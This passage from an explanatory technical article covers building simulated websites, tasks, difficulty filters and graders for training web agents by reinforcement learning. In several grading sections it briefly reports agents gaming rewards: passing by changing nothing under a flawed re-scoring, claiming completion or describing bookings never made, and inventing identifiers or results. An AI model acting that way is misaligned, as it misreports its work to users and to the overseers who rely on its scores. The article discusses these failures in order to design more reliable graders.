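| Forums | 11 | 127,000 posts, 2.55 million comments |
| Music streaming | 42 | 2,500 songs, 544 playlists |
| Lodging | 23 | 3,700 listings, 5,300 reviews, 6,100 users |

The other two are the date-picker and search-filter environments, each built around a single control. The researchers reserve some designs for testing, including scroll wheels and pickers for fiscal quarters.

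The number of records in an environment is a poor guide to how much work its tasks take. The lodging database has about 180,000 rows and the forum database has 4 million, but the lodging tasks are the longest. Successful recorded rollouts average nearly 34 actions for lodging, 17 for the forums and fewer than five for the filter environment. A booking involves search, listing, availability and payment, which are spread across the lodging site's 87 or so routes.

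To build an environment, people first write a few example scenarios, tasks and features. AI agents expand these into a specification, and then into claims about the site that another agent can check. For the invented lodging site, one claim might be that after a guest books flat E for 12 to 15 March, a second guest searching for 13 March no longer finds it. Agents write the database, server code and interface only after writing these claims.

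Each agent has an engineer's tools, including a terminal, a browser it can control and direct access to the database. One group of agents builds the site, and another checks every claim by operating the site and reading its database. A third group sorts the failures by cause, so that one repair can fix many of them, and a fourth makes the repairs. An environment moves on to the task-writing stage when at least 95% of its claims hold and no remaining fault counts as a blocker. Pandya and colleagues still found faults after this stage, some of which made whole groups of tasks impossible.

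### By hand, by coding agent or by imagination

If an agent books flat E and then opens its list of bookings, the list should show the booking with the right nights and the €264 price. How reliably it does so depends on how the builder made the site.

Engineers who code a site by hand write the rule that links the two pages, and they can compare their copy with the original screen by screen, as Halluminate did. This method is the most likely to capture details missing from manuals, but the copy may still be wrong because outsiders can't see a company's server code and have to infer its rules by testing the site. Coding by hand is also slow and expensive, as the $300,000 price of a good Slack replica suggests.

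VeriEnv uses a coding agent built on GPT-5.2 to copy real sites. The agent receives screenshots of a site and writes the pages, the server code, a database and commands for querying that database directly. It then tests the site in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. VeriEnv copied 149 sites. Each took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and about 50 tasks. All 149 therefore cost about $540, less than 3% of the $20,000 that a single simple replica can cost.

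Screenshots show what a site looks like but little about its rules. A screenshot of the lodging site's checkout doesn't show what happens when the card fails or how much a late cancellation costs, so the coding agent has to guess. The copies can therefore look better than they work. Four computer-science graduate students rated the appearance of a sample of copies 4.7 out of 5, but the search function worked only 81% of the time.

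The coding agent produces a real application, so flat E's booking will stay in the database once the server has recorded it. Consistency is much less of a problem than getting the rules right. The lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy AI-written sites accepted that there are good reasons to use clones, but blamed careless building for "a large amount of useless bad environments". Echoverse also relies on coding agents. Its main safeguard is that people specify the flows at the start and other agents check them, so the builders work from more than pictures.

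*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamGym, a system that replaces the application with a language model. The model receives the agent's action, the history of the rollout, the task and a few similar steps from a store of earlier rollouts. It reasons about what the action would do, then writes a text description of the resulting page, listing its links, buttons and contents. It also determines the reward, which is 1 if the task ends in success and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model on recorded rollouts from existing test environments, with added explanations of why each action had the effect it did.

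One model replaces T, O and the grader from the formal definition, and there is no database. This removes much of the engineering, since a reset is just a new conversation and the same model can generate new tasks without anyone building a page for them. But the model has to run for every page the agent visits, and an agent that clicks on positions in a screenshot can't practise on text descriptions.

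The greater weakness is consistency, because Flat E's price and the new booking exist only in the text of the rollout so far. Chen and colleagues give the model the history to keep pages consistent and retrieved examples to reduce invented facts, but it could still list the flat at €88 and charge €92 at the checkout. If it then counted the booking as correct, there would be no separate record to check it against.

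Chen and colleagues argue that training doesn't need perfectly realistic environments, only experience that is varied, informative and causally grounded, meaning that actions have the right consequences. They report good training results with this approach. The argument is convincing for general habits, such as opening a flat's page before reserving it. It is weaker for the Lisbon task, where the right answer depends on exact prices and which nights are free. A model working from memory is most likely to get these details wrong, while a database stores them exactly.

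### Running hundreds of copies

Pandya and colleagues collect all 128 rollouts for an update at the same time, so they need 128 database copies and 128 browsers. Lu and colleagues allow up to 512 rollouts in parallel. At this scale, the time and disk space each copy needs become a serious constraint.

Developers usually package a site in a container, which bundles a program with its files and keeps it separate from its neighbours. Docker, the most common container software, lets copies share their original files until one of them changes a file, and then duplicates that whole file. This works badly for a database, which may consist of a few enormous files. Changing one row can mean copying gigabytes. Lu and colleagues use a different container system, Incus, on a file system that duplicates only the small block of disk that changed. For a simulated shop from WebArena, this made a large difference:

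| For each copy | Docker | Incus |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start | 8.96 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
| Disk space | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

Two hundred copies would take up about 1,360 GiB of disk space with Docker and 5.5 GiB with Incus. Memory then becomes the limit. Lu and colleagues ran more than 200 copies on one machine with 1,024 GiB of memory. Each copy of the shop uses 1.74 GiB, so that machine would run out of memory at about 590 copies, fewer than the thousands of rollouts they write of scaling to on a single machine.

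The sites still need far less hardware than the model. In the team's training run, four machines without GPUs hosted all the sites, while 64 H200 GPUs ran and updated the model. Each update used 200 rollouts, averaging 11 turns each, and took about 12 minutes. Incus can also clone a container while it is running, so a builder could start many rollouts at the lodging site's checkout without repeating the search each time.

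Pages on a crowded machine load at unpredictable speeds. Many systems wait a fixed time after each action, which wastes time on fast pages and shows the agent a half-finished version of slow ones. Lu and colleagues' system waits until the page has had no outstanding network requests for a short period, such as half a second, and reports an explicit error if that never happens. This makes rollouts more comparable, but the agent rarely sees a half-loaded page, so a builder who wants to train for slow connections has to add such pages deliberately.

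Many environments from different builders are easier to run if they all respond to the same commands. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation describes an open framework with this aim. A training program calls "reset" to begin a rollout, "step" to carry out an action and "state" to inspect the current situation, whether the environment is a browser, a game or a coding tool. Each environment runs in a container and can be on a different machine from the model. According to Hugging Face's *Core API* reference page, builders have to declare whether their environment supports several sessions at once. If it does, each connection can have its own instance, up to a set maximum.

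The committee that coordinates OpenEnv includes Nvidia, Mercor and Meta's PyTorch group, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). The documentation still calls OpenEnv experimental and warns that its commands may change. A shared set of commands also does not make a site's rules accurate.

### Disputes over copying

In the clearest documented dispute, United Airlines discovered a replica of its site in the summer of 2025 and sent a takedown notice to the replica's maker, Div Garg's start-up AGI, alleging that it violated copyright, The Star reports. Garg says he isn't worried about further action now that his company has removed names and logos from its replicas. John Qian, whose start-up Matrices also builds replicas, isn't worried either but concedes that the law is not completely settled.

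Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, thinks training AI on replicas of real sites could violate copyright, although courts may eventually permit it. "These companies are shooting first and asking questions later," she told The New York Times. Removing a logo makes people less likely to mistake a replica for the real site, but it doesn't settle whether the builder may copy the rest. Some start-ups post their replicas online to advertise to AI companies, but most replicas never appear on the public internet, so the small number of public disputes doesn't show that site owners accept the practice.

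Pandya and colleagues avoid part of the problem by imitating a type of application instead of a particular product and naming each environment after its purpose. VeriEnv's method is more open to complaints because each of its 149 sites began with screenshots of a real company's pages. The sites cost $3.60 each, so one research group can give many companies grounds to complain.

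## Writing tasks and setting their difficulty

The lodging site now has flats, calendars and a checkout, but an agent can't practise on it until someone writes tasks. Amazon AGI Lab has found that most of what an agent learns comes from well-designed tasks, and that their design matters more than their number.

### What makes a task instructive

Amazon's example of a poor task is "Buy a shirt". An agent can earn the reward by buying the first shirt it sees. The task "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" requires the agent to search, filter, compare prices over several pages of results and check the fabric and size before it pays.

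A constraint makes a task harder only if ignoring it leads to a wrong answer. The Lisbon task includes flats A to D for this reason. Task writers therefore have to know the seed data.

The task must also refer to records that exist. Pandya and colleagues base their goals on records in the database and run a query to get the correct answer when they write the task. *WebFactory* (2026) describes a generator that starts from a map of the site's pages, the actions each page allows and the usual user flows, so its tasks never involve a page or a fact that the site lacks. Tasks can require the agent to find information, change something on the site, or do both. Of the 353 tasks in Pandya and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run, 65 require only information, 108 require only a change and 180 require both.

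Finally, it must be clear which answers are correct. If two suitable flats both cost €88, "the cheapest" has two correct answers, and a grader that expects one of them will fail agents that book the other. The writer can change a price, add a tie-break or let the grader accept both. "A nice flat near the centre" needs a maximum distance and a minimum rating, or a user the agent can ask. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by OpenEnv's maintainers, recommends deciding what information the agent receives and what counts as completion before choosing a reward.

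### An easy, a medium and a hard version

The writer can produce three versions of the lodging task from the six flats in the seed data. Flat E is now named Casa Graça.

| Version | Instruction | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Book Casa Graça for four guests, 12 to 15 March | Flat E, €264 |
| Medium | Book the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for four guests, 12 to 15 March, with free cancellation | Flat E, €264 |
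| Hard | Book the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for four guests, with free cancellation, for any three nights in a row between 10 and 20 March. If several dates cost the same, take the earliest. Then tell the host that we will arrive after 10 pm | Flat C from 10 to 13 March, €237, and a message to its host |

The easy version uses only the search box, the calendar, the guest counter and the checkout. The medium version also requires the agent to compare flats. In the hard version, the agent can choose among eight arrival dates. Flat C is already booked on the night of 14 March, so it is unavailable for three of those dates, but it is the cheapest suitable flat for the other five. Without the tie-break, the task would have five correct answers. An agent that has learned from the other versions to book flat E will fail.

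The three versions also share most of their steps, so progress on one should help with the next. A researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain wanted tasks to build on common skills in this way.

Bai and colleagues measure difficulty by counting the facts a grader must confirm. A task with one to three facts is easy, four to six medium, and seven or more hard. The easy lodging task has three facts (flat, dates and guests), the medium one six, and the hard one eight. In their data, agents took an average of 7.8 steps on easy tasks, 9.9 on medium ones and 11.9 on hard ones.

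They also use the number of facts in a task to make easier tasks from hard ones. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the event. A language model sorts the task's nine facts into groups of two, three and four, then uses different combinations of these groups to write five smaller tasks with three to seven facts each. The smaller tasks make sense if the original does.

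Counting facts doesn't require running an agent, but it is a poor guide to how a particular model will do. A model that easily handles six ordinary filters may fail at a three-fact booking on a site with a scroll-wheel calendar. Turing's *TimeGrid*, a simulated calendar site with 31 tasks, instead grades difficulty by a model's results. A task is easy if the model succeeds in more than two thirds of eight attempts, and hard if it succeeds in a third or fewer or typically needs more than 80 steps. For one model, 15 tasks were easy, one was medium and 15 were hard.

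### The arithmetic of difficulty

Group-relative training learns from differences between attempts, so it needs a mixed group, with at least one success and at least one failure. Suppose the model succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and the developer runs *G* independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability *p*^*G*, and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

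1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

For a task with a 2% pass rate, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85, so there is about a 15% chance of a mixed group, with both passes and failures. With 64 attempts, the probability that all fail drops to 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27, and the chance of a mixed group rises to about 73%.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Mixed groups with 64 attempts |
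|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

The model never solves the tasks in the top row, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no method of selecting tasks can get a training signal from them.

Larger groups also don't produce more successes overall. On tasks with a 2% pass rate, 128 rollouts produce two or three successes on average, however they are divided. A larger group makes success on a particular task more likely, but leaves fewer rollouts for other tasks. Sixteen tasks with eight attempts each yield an average of 2.4 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures, while two tasks with 64 attempts each yield 1.5.

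Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they update the model. If three of eight attempts at the Lisbon task succeed, the average reward is 0.375, so each success counts for +0.625 and each failure for −0.375. If only one succeeds, it counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125. Standard GRPO then divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation, which raises the lone success to 2.65 but each of the three successes only to 1.29. Pandya and colleagues leave out this division because it gives extra weight to nearly unanimous groups, which come mostly from the easiest and hardest tasks.

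The formula assumes a reward of 0 or 1, but a grader that gives partial credit can also distinguish between failed attempts. The formula also applies only to methods that compare attempts. Bai and colleagues train the model to repeat its successful rollouts, so a task it always solves still affects the weights, though mostly by reinforcing what the model already does.

### Bands, filters and moving targets

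Developers differ widely in how often they want a model to succeed at a task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Amazon concentrates on tasks that its agent currently solves about 30 to 70% of the time. Pandya and colleagues ran the starting model four times on every candidate task and kept those it solved one, two or three times.

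Minimum pass rates of 2% and 30% can both be sensible because they serve different purposes. A lab buying tasks wants some that will become useful later, whereas a program selecting tasks for the next update should avoid wasting rollouts now. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of those at 0% come within reach as the model improves. The same person would drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts still contains both successes and failures 94% of the time, so the better reason to drop the task is probably that the model has less left to learn from it and a harder one would make better use of the computing.

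*DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to set its band of pass rates. It requires at least 80% of groups to be mixed and chooses pass rates from 20 to 80%, where the mixed share is at least 83.2% for groups of eight.

A filter of four attempts is much less precise than a band. The chance that a task survives it follows from the same formula with *G* = 4. The filter discards one in eight tasks with a 50% pass rate, which are the tasks an agent would learn the most from. It discards about 41% of tasks with a 20% pass rate but keeps 19% of those with a 5% pass rate. Tasks that survive can still be hard. Of the 353 that Pandya and colleagues used, they labelled 189 as hard and 40 as easy.

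They also acknowledge that the filter measures difficulty for the starting model, which changes with every update. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ways to handle this. Developers can retest all tasks from time to time, but the results become outdated between tests. They can also run extra tasks at every update and discard groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, but the discarded rollouts still use compute. At a 2% pass rate and eight attempts per group, this takes about 54 rollouts for each mixed group. The paper's own method trains an estimator to predict a task's pass rate before any rollout and runs only the tasks with middling predictions.

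Amazon's sampler tracks each task's recent results and adjusts how often it draws that task. Bai and colleagues fix the proportions of easy, medium and hard tasks in advance. About 80% of their tasks are easy, but they train on a mix of 20% easy, 50% medium and 30% hard.

Where software generates the tasks, it can also change the difficulty itself. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each environment has a difficulty *d*, which changes after every round:

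new *d* = *d* + β × (success rate − τ)

Here τ is the target success rate and β controls the size of the change. The result stays between zero and a maximum. In the paper's example, β is 2 and τ is 0.5. With these values, if the lodging site measured difficulty by the number of constraints and started at four, eight successes out of eight would raise it to five, and eight failures would lower it to three. The system temporarily retires an environment if, for example, its success rate stays at zero for five rounds.

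### What the filters discard

A task may fail such a filter through bad luck. One with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 1,023 mathematics questions and labelled a question difficult if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They predict that, with eight attempts per question, two measurements of an unchanged model would agree on only 63% of the questions that either labels difficult. Reaching 80% agreement would take about 40 attempts per question. An earlier selection rule had excluded 218 questions because they never earned a reward in training. The model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

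Such errors did little visible damage to training. Two versions of the filter, which removed about 5% and 28% of the usable signal, produced models less than one percentage point apart in accuracy. The experiment wasn't sensitive enough to rule out small differences, and a builder with 90 expensive web tasks can spare fewer of them than a researcher with a thousand mathematics questions. Still, Chakma and colleagues give good reason to postpone a task that scores low in a few attempts rather than delete it.

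Other unsolved tasks are broken. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes an AI system that selects training tasks for agents and diagnoses what went wrong in them. The system flagged 75 of 1,581 web tasks (4.7%) at least once as impossible or unreliably graded. To guard against broken tasks, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a task with a pass rate of zero only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Making a broken task easier can hide the fault, and Pandya and colleagues never weaken a goal merely to raise the pass rate.

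The filters also remove deliberately impossible tasks, where the right action is to stop and tell the user why. The pass rate on such a task is the share of attempts in which the agent stops for the right reason. A model that never stops will score zero out of four, so the filter discards the task for the model that most needs it. Many impossible tasks are excluded before the filters run. *WebFactory*'s generator prevents them by design, and the feasibility check in Echoverse looks for goals that no interface could satisfy. Yet agents clearly need practice with these tasks. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, before YouTube existed, and it sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling.

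In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) build impossible tasks with a method that could also be used for a lodging site. They start with a task that can be completed and change one requirement or one fact about the environment, keeping the original for comparison. In some variants, something necessary is missing from the start. For example, the user asks for eleven deleted records when only five ever existed. Other variants have contradictory or incomplete instructions, or an obstacle that the agent discovers only after it has begun. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a more automatic method, which finds a tool that every successful attempt used and removes it. On a website, this might mean removing the button that cancels a booking.

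For the Lisbon task, the builder can mark every suitable flat as taken on 13 March and leave the instruction unchanged. The site still offers flats that are too small or non-refundable, so the agent has to check them before concluding that none is suitable. The grader gives a reward of 1 only if the agent books nothing and explains that no suitable flat is available. If the model never stops, the builder can start with an easier version in which the search page shows a "no results" message.

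The grader should check what the agent does as well as what it notices. In one of Chen, Hayashi and colleagues' tests, an agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks, but it also stopped properly, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. Rewarding only stopping can make an agent worse at tasks that are possible. When they selected the agent's instructions and control software purely by how well it stopped, its success on separate, possible customer-service tasks fell from 19 out of 32 to 9. A version selected on both kinds of task solved 19 and never gave up needlessly. They made one attempt per task and did not change the model's weights, so the figures are only suggestive for training.

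### Exact names and ordinary descriptions

The wording of a task can affect its difficulty as much as the site does. Calendar Gym, built by the data vendor Turing, is a simulated calendar service that agents operate through more than 25 software tools. In Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), agents asked to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar succeeded 89% of the time when the instruction contained the calendar's exact identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary words.

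Bob has several calendars, with names such as "bob-development" and "bob-personal", so an agent that gets only a description has to look up the right one. Some agents took the first match without checking it. Others looked up the same calendar repeatedly or made up an identifier. Turing also examined 500 failed tool calls in the environment. In 51% of them, the agent chose the right tool but filled in its details wrongly, and in 23% it chose the wrong tool.

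By the mixed-group formula, rewording this task raises the share of useful groups from 61% to 98% with eight attempts per group. A task that was nearly ready to be retired becomes one of the most useful, without any change to the site. But the description must still identify a single record. "The flat with the blue door that we stayed in last May" works if the account's booking history contains exactly one such flat. If it contains two, the agent has to guess unless it can ask someone.

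### Simulated users

When a task requires the agent to talk to someone, another language model usually plays that person. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the model playing the customer receives a description of what the customer wants, and the agent has to find this out through conversation. The agent can look up and change airline bookings or shop orders, within the company's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result.

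A simulated user on the lodging site might be given the city, the dates and the need for free cancellation, but start by saying only "I need a flat in Lisbon". It could mention the four guests only when the agent asks, and add a fifth halfway through. This lets the agent practise asking questions and revising a plan.

Simulated customers are usually easier for an agent to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with models. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models trained to imitate people or play characters, which the researchers attribute to the models'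 trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

Short messages made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's, and 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might begin with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". People complained when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulators often suggested another approach.

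Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *Lost in Simulation*, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

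Both studies concern testing, but the same errors would distort the choice of training tasks. A rule that retires tasks at 70% success would drop one that an agent completes 78% of the time with a simulator, even if the agent completes it only 64% of the time with real people and could still learn from it. An agent that always receives the dates and guest count in the first message gets no practice at asking for them.

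Telling a simulator how people behave is not enough to make it more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Their human participants were also playing a part, and most came from the English-speaking United States. Zhou and colleagues recommend discouraging simulators from revealing everything at once, and checking conclusions by having people repeat a smaller selection of tasks.

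Simulated users create a problem in training that doesn't arise in testing. If the user volunteers the guest count in five of eight attempts and withholds it in the other three, some of the difference in reward will come from what the user happened to say. The builder can reduce this by fixing in advance which facts the user reveals unprompted and when the fifth guest joins the trip, so that the model playing the user chooses only the phrasing.

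## Scoring an attempt

When an attempt at the Lisbon task ends, a grader can use the site's database, the agent's closing message, and a record of the agent's actions and screenshots. The main kinds of grader use different parts of this evidence, so an attempt that earns full reward from one may earn nothing from another.

### Comparing the database before and after

The grader for the Lisbon task compares the starting database with the final one and checks whether the booking of flat E is among the differences. If it checked only the final state, an attempt could pass because of a record that was there from the start.

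Graders differ in how closely the change has to match. Garg and colleagues write a set of assertions about stored values for each task, and every one has to match exactly. Pandya and colleagues give a language model, GPT-4.1, the list of differences and a description of the required change, and ask whether that change is there. An exact check might reject a correct booking because the agent added a note for the host, while the language model can ignore the note. The model never receives the screenshots or the agent's account of what it did, so a false claim by the agent can't affect the score.

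The database doesn't show how the agent reached its result. An agent that picked flat E at random earns the same reward as one that read the cancellation terms. The comparison can also miss a change that the agent later undid, such as a booking it cancelled for free on a site that deletes cancelled bookings. It also can't distinguish an agent that correctly books nothing from one that gives up at once, so the grader for an impossible task also checks the agent's explanation.

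The timing of the comparison also matters. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader resets the database and replays the reference solution to work out the correct final state. The grader doesn't restore the agent's version, so a program that scores the attempt again later checks the reference solution's database instead and passes the attempt. The researchers demonstrated this with an agent that said goodbye and changed nothing.

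### Matching a reported answer

Some tasks only require the agent to find information, such as the total price of the cheapest suitable flat. Nothing in the database needs to change, so the grader compares the agent's reply with a reference answer, which is €264 in this example.

Simple text matching rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. When the answer is €264, a check for exactly "€264" rejects "264 euros in total", while a check that the reply contains "264" accepts "€1,264". *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote of five language-model judges to reduce both kinds of mistake. It also fixed labeling errors in 71 of the benchmark's 812 tasks, which better matching would not have corrected.

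A grading program can look up the reference answer in the site's own data. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, one such program sorts a copied site's flats in Columbus, Ohio, by price and requires the agent's reply to include the name of the first one. People who reviewed a sample of these programs judged 76% of them correct.

Pandya and colleagues again use a language model, with written rules on what counts as equivalent. It accepts $288 for $287.62, for example. It may also accept a count that is slightly off because of how the site divides its results into pages. That seems risky, because an agent that mistakes a cut-off list for a complete one makes this kind of error. If 11 flats match and the first page shows ten, an agent that answers "ten" might pass.

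When a task requires both an answer and a change to the site, Pandya and colleagues use the lower of the two scores, so the agent has to get both right.

### A checklist scored by a language model

The hard version of the lodging task also requires a message to the host about a late arrival. There are many good ways to write one, so no single reference text will do. Mehta and colleagues have experts write a checklist for each task, and a language model decides whether each item is met. The reward is the share of items met:

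*r* = (1 ÷ |*C*|) × Σ 1[item *c* is met]

Here *C* is the checklist, |*C*| is the number of items on it, and the term in square brackets is 1 if an item is met and 0 otherwise. A typical item in the computer-parts business requires the reply to point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

For the Lisbon booking, a checklist might require that the flat is in Lisbon, has two bedrooms, is booked for the right nights, is booked for four guests, has free cancellation, and is the cheapest flat that meets the other requirements. An agent that books flat D, which is non-refundable, fails the fifth item and therefore also the sixth. This single mistake reduces the reward to 4/6, or about 0.67.

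Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, call this a cascading error and recommend making the items independent. They also found that language models add requirements to checklists that the task doesn't include. A model that writes the checklist and scores the attempt in the same step tends to fit the items to what the agent did, so the researchers generate the checklist from the task alone. Some items are conditional. For example, "book flat F if flat E is taken" counts only if another guest has taken flat E. Better checklists accounted for roughly half of their grader's improvement in agreement with people.

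Mehta and colleagues use a judge that scores the agent's final response. This suits a support desk, where much of the work is the reply. On the lodging site, an agent could describe a perfect booking it never made, so the judge would also need to see the database differences.

### Scoring every step

These graders provide little information about the middle of an attempt. Pandya and colleagues point out that most intermediate states of a database are neither right nor wrong, so a fifty-turn attempt gets a single grade at the end. They therefore add a second language-model judge, which scores every turn 0 or 1.

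This judge receives the screenshot from before each action, with the click target marked. A turn scores 1 if the action clearly took effect and the next turn builds on it. It scores 0 if the action was a repeat, an error, aimless scrolling or part of a loop, or if the agent stopped too early. The judge's instructions are to compare consecutive screenshots and disregard the agent's own account.

On the lodging site, such a judge would discourage clicking repeatedly on a greyed-out date. But it mainly measures whether an action worked, not whether it was the right action. Pressing "reserve" on flat D works, even though it is the wrong action. Scrolling down to the cancellation terms leaves the agent on the same page with nothing booked, so the judge has to recognise that the scroll had a purpose.

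The training program adds the two rewards for each turn and, as usual in group-relative training, subtracts an average:

*R*(turn) = *R*(outcome) + λ × *R*(step), with λ = 1

*A*(turn) = *R*(turn) − average *R* over every turn of every attempt at the same task

Every turn of a successful attempt receives the full outcome reward of 1. The advantage, *A*, is positive for turns that training encourages and negative for those it discourages.

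Suppose three of eight attempts at the Lisbon task succeed, each attempt has 20 turns, and 15 turns in each take effect. The average outcome reward is 0.375 and the average step reward is 0.75, so the program subtracts 1.125 from every turn:

| | Turn took effect | Turn did not |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Failed attempt | −0.125 | −1.125 |

If all eight attempts fail, a turn that took effect gets +0.25 and one that didn't gets −0.75. The model therefore still learns from these failures, which weakens the case for discarding tasks that the starting model always fails. But the step judge alone then determines what the model learns. If all eight attempts wrongly book flat D, pressing "reserve" on it still gets +0.25 because the click took effect.

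Three design choices limit the influence of the step reward. First, the last turn gets no step reward if the outcome is wrong, so the agent can't earn a point by declaring the task complete at a plausible moment. Second, declaring completion with the wrong outcome carries a penalty of 0.1. Third, the step judge scores only training attempts. Pandya and colleagues measure progress on separate tasks by outcome alone, so a model that had only learned to make clicks that register would show no improvement on those tasks.

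The first two couplings target the decision to stop, and the third detects a problem without preventing it. Earlier in an attempt, only the outcome reward offsets the step reward, and both have the same maximum, so a useful click on the way to the wrong flat gets the same −0.125 as a wasted click on the way to the right one.

### Outcome reward or partial credit

An outcome reward measures whether the user got what they wanted, but it treats all failures alike. Suppose five of eight attempts book flat D and three book flat F, which meets every condition except being the cheapest. An outcome reward gives all eight a 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The six-item checklist gives flat D 0.67 and flat F 0.83. The average is 0.73, so training encourages the flat F attempts by 0.10 and discourages the flat D attempts by 0.06. This makes sense, because flat F costs only €21 more than the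 correct flat for the whole stay, and the user can cancel the booking.

But the checklist also ranks flat D far above booking nothing, which scores 0. Most users would rather have no booking than a non-refundable one for €246 that they didn't want, so the share of items met can be a poor measure of how useful a result is. A builder could fix this case by giving no credit unless the flat has free cancellation. Mehta and colleagues give partial credit in training, but in their published results they count a task as passed only if every item is met.

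Partial credit can also come from the database instead of a judge. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, give each task a set of conditions that a program can check along the way, such as filling in a form correctly or creating the right record. Progress, written Ψ, is the weighted share of conditions met so far. The reward for a step is

*r* = [task complete] + α × (Ψ after − Ψ before) − γ × [site rejected the change] − η

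The terms in square brackets are 1 if true and 0 if not. The constants α and γ weight progress and rejected changes, and η is a small penalty for every step. Because the formula rewards changes in progress, undoing a step loses exactly the reward that step earned. An agent that keeps switching the guest count between one and four therefore gains nothing from it and loses η each time.

With this progress reward, their agent succeeded at 58.7% of tasks on unfamiliar synthetic sites, compared with 42.6% without it. That is a large difference, but the agent had fewer than 10 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model Pandya and colleagues trained. A model that small probably succeeds less often by chance, which makes partial credit especially useful. The conditions can also include visiting particular pages, so an agent that finds a legitimate shortcut may miss credit.

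Rosset and colleagues keep two separate scores, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got the result. An agent that reaches a login page without a password can get full marks for its work and still fail the task. This separation is most useful on the live web, where sites block agents unpredictably. On a simulated site, the builder decides when the agent gets blocked and can define stopping and reporting the problem as the correct outcome.

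Partial credit is therefore most useful for tasks that the agent almost never completes. If the agent already succeeds at the Lisbon task in three of eight attempts, the outcome reward gives it plenty to learn from and doesn't risk rewarding expensive near misses.

### How often graders are wrong

A grader can fail a successful attempt or pass a failed one. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had experts label 1,302 attempts from five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders missed 44% of the successes, and 16% of the attempts they passed were failures. The 12 language-model judges in the study generally missed fewer successes, but at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures.

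*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had actually succeeded in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. WebArena, which relies partly on matching answers, had wrongly failed five of 23 attempts, while WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had wrongly failed none of 24. This favours database checks, but the samples are small, and the study didn't examine how many failed attempts the benchmarks had scored as successes.

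Reviewers need rules for overturning a grader's verdict. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) changes a failure to a success only if evidence shows that the agent met the requirements and the grader rejected it for a reason such as formatting. The agent's own memory of having done the task isn't enough.

Rosset and colleagues measured both kinds of error for three language-model judges that work from screenshots. They used 140 attempts labelled by their own annotators and 106 labelled by outside annotators:

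| Judge | Failures passed (own / outside labels) | Successes missed (own / outside labels) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

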